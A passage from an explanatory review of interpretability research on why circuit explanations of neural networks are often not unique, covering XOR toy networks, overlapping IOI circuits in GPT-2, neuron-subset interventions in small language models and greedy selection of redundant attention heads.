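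They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two algorithms that build XOR out of simpler gates and looking for neurons that matched the intermediate steps. A match counted only if changing the neurons had the same effect as changing the corresponding step. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. No network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates.

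These counts include circuits that contain a smaller perfect circuit, so they overstate the number of separate mechanisms. Méloux and colleagues report that preferring the simplest circuit still left more than one explanation.

The two-run count still determines PN for any given group, however many other circuits exist, so non-uniqueness is different from non-identifiability in Pearl's sense. Non-uniqueness instead means that showing a circuit can do the task doesn't establish that the network does it that way.

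#### Low-overlap circuits in GPT-2

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for the same problem in pretrained models. They searched GPT-2 for a set of connections that could perform IOI with all others set to zero, then repeated the search with a penalty for reusing connections. Two of the resulting circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and chose the right name every time. They shared only 96 connections, about twice the number expected by chance.

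Removing either circuit from the full model cut accuracy to about 46%, so both seem necessary as well as sufficient. If monotonicity holds for every combination of connections, this is possible only because the circuits overlap. Removing a set that shares no connections with a sufficient circuit would leave that circuit intact, so the model would still answer correctly and the removed set would not be necessary.

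Chen and colleagues argue that the shared part is not an essential core either. Across 20 circuits, the overlap shrank to 11 connections. Yet those 11 alone were still more than 90% accurate, and just three reached 86.7%. The three connections run from the input to the first MLP layer, from that layer to L10H7, and from L10H7 to the output.

L10H7 is the copy-suppression head, which lowers the right answer's score in the intact model. It may succeed here because it has lost the inputs that direct its attention. If it attends equally to every word, it suppresses "John" twice and "Mary" once, which leaves "Mary" ahead. The three connections would then be sufficient for the task, but through a different mechanism from the one the head normally uses.

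When Chen and colleagues excluded these three connections, they could not find an accurate circuit for IOI as a whole, but they did find accurate circuits for each order of the names separately. With the order fixed, the answer is always the first name or always the second, so a circuit could choose by position without detecting the repeated name. These circuits are therefore weaker evidence that the full task has an alternative mechanism.

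#### Different sets that change an answer

Yavuz tested every subset of 12 selected neurons on two-step questions, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King* (Scar). Yavuz set the neurons to the values they had on the simpler question of who the main character is, which often made the model favour "Simba".

| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
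| Questions where all 12 neurons changed the preferred answer | 10 of 11 | 10 of 11 | 8 of 10 |
| Size of the smallest subset that did so | 1–6 | 1–8 | 1–7 |
| Questions where two non-overlapping subsets each did so | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

Random groups of 12 never changed the preference. Replacing either of the non-overlapping subsets stops the model from preferring the right answer, so each is necessary for that answer under this replacement, and neither is a backup for the other. For example, if the right answer leads by 2 logits and each of four neurons contributes slightly more than 1, replacing any two of them will change the result.

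This also explains why non-overlapping subsets were more common when the lead was small. Among questions where the full group changed the preference, such subsets existed for 13 of the 15 with a lead below 4 logits, but only 4 of the 13 with a larger lead. Yavuz chose the 4-logit cut-off after seeing some of the results.

#### Different circuits or different mechanisms?

Circuits with different parts may still perform the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models on a task that involves copying a token from earlier in a sequence. Circuits found with rare tokens differed from those found with common ones, but connections found with one kind of token also helped with the other. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. They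 conclude that different connections are not enough to show that the mechanisms differ.

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) reports a less reassuring result for IOI in GPT-2 small. Mahale varied seven choices researchers must make, such as the ablation method and the score, and obtained 7,561 usable results. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of its connections. Circuits also tended to succeed on different prompts, with agreement barely above chance (a kappa of 0.015). The most common conclusion was that early layers contributed the most, and the next most common was that late layers did.

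Part of this disagreement comes from comparing circuits of very different sizes. A third had 10 connections and more than a quarter had 10,000, and a 10-connection circuit can overlap with a 10,000-connection circuit by at most 0.1%. Accuracy ranged from 51% to 95% depending on size, so many of these circuits could hardly do the task and were not competing explanations of it. Among circuits of the same size, 27% of pairs still differed in which layers mattered most.

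Another reply is that uniqueness may not matter. Méloux and colleagues accept that several explanations can be useful if each lets a researcher predict or control the model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes cases where the data cannot separate several explanations from cases where the network has several sufficient pathways. It recommends restricting the kinds of explanation allowed in the first case and performing more targeted interventions in the second. The relevant intervention for testing necessity is to remove the proposed circuit and see whether the rest of the model can still do the task.

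### Choosing heads after removing earlier choices

Researchers can also take redundancy into account while they build a group. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* starts with the 30 heads that do the most damage when removed individually. A greedy search removes the most damaging head, then repeatedly adds the head that does the most *further* damage with all earlier choices still removed:

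gain of head *h* = damage from removing the chosen heads and *h* − damage from removing the chosen heads

It stops after ten heads, or when the gain falls below 5% of the first head's effect.

Suppose removing head A lowers the score by 1.0, head C by 0.4 and head B by 0.1, but removing B after A lowers it by a further 1.5. Ranking the heads by their separate effects gives A, C, B. The greedy search chooses A and then B, because removing B has a much larger effect once A is gone.

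In all five models tested, the greedy group overlapped only partly with the 20 heads chosen by scoring each one separately. The number of heads in both groups divided by the number in at least one group was 0.12 to 0.20, yet the paper describes the two groups as equally damaging. This ratio is low partly because the greedy group has at most ten heads, which limits the ratio to 0.5. The 20 heads also had to affect retrieval more than other tasks, which the greedy search did not require.

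Unlike conditional co-ablation, the greedy search does not need a known primary set. But it does not subtract a head's effect in the intact model, so a large gain does not show that the head was a backup. It can also miss backups, because a head that has no effect until another head is removed may never enter the initial list of 30.
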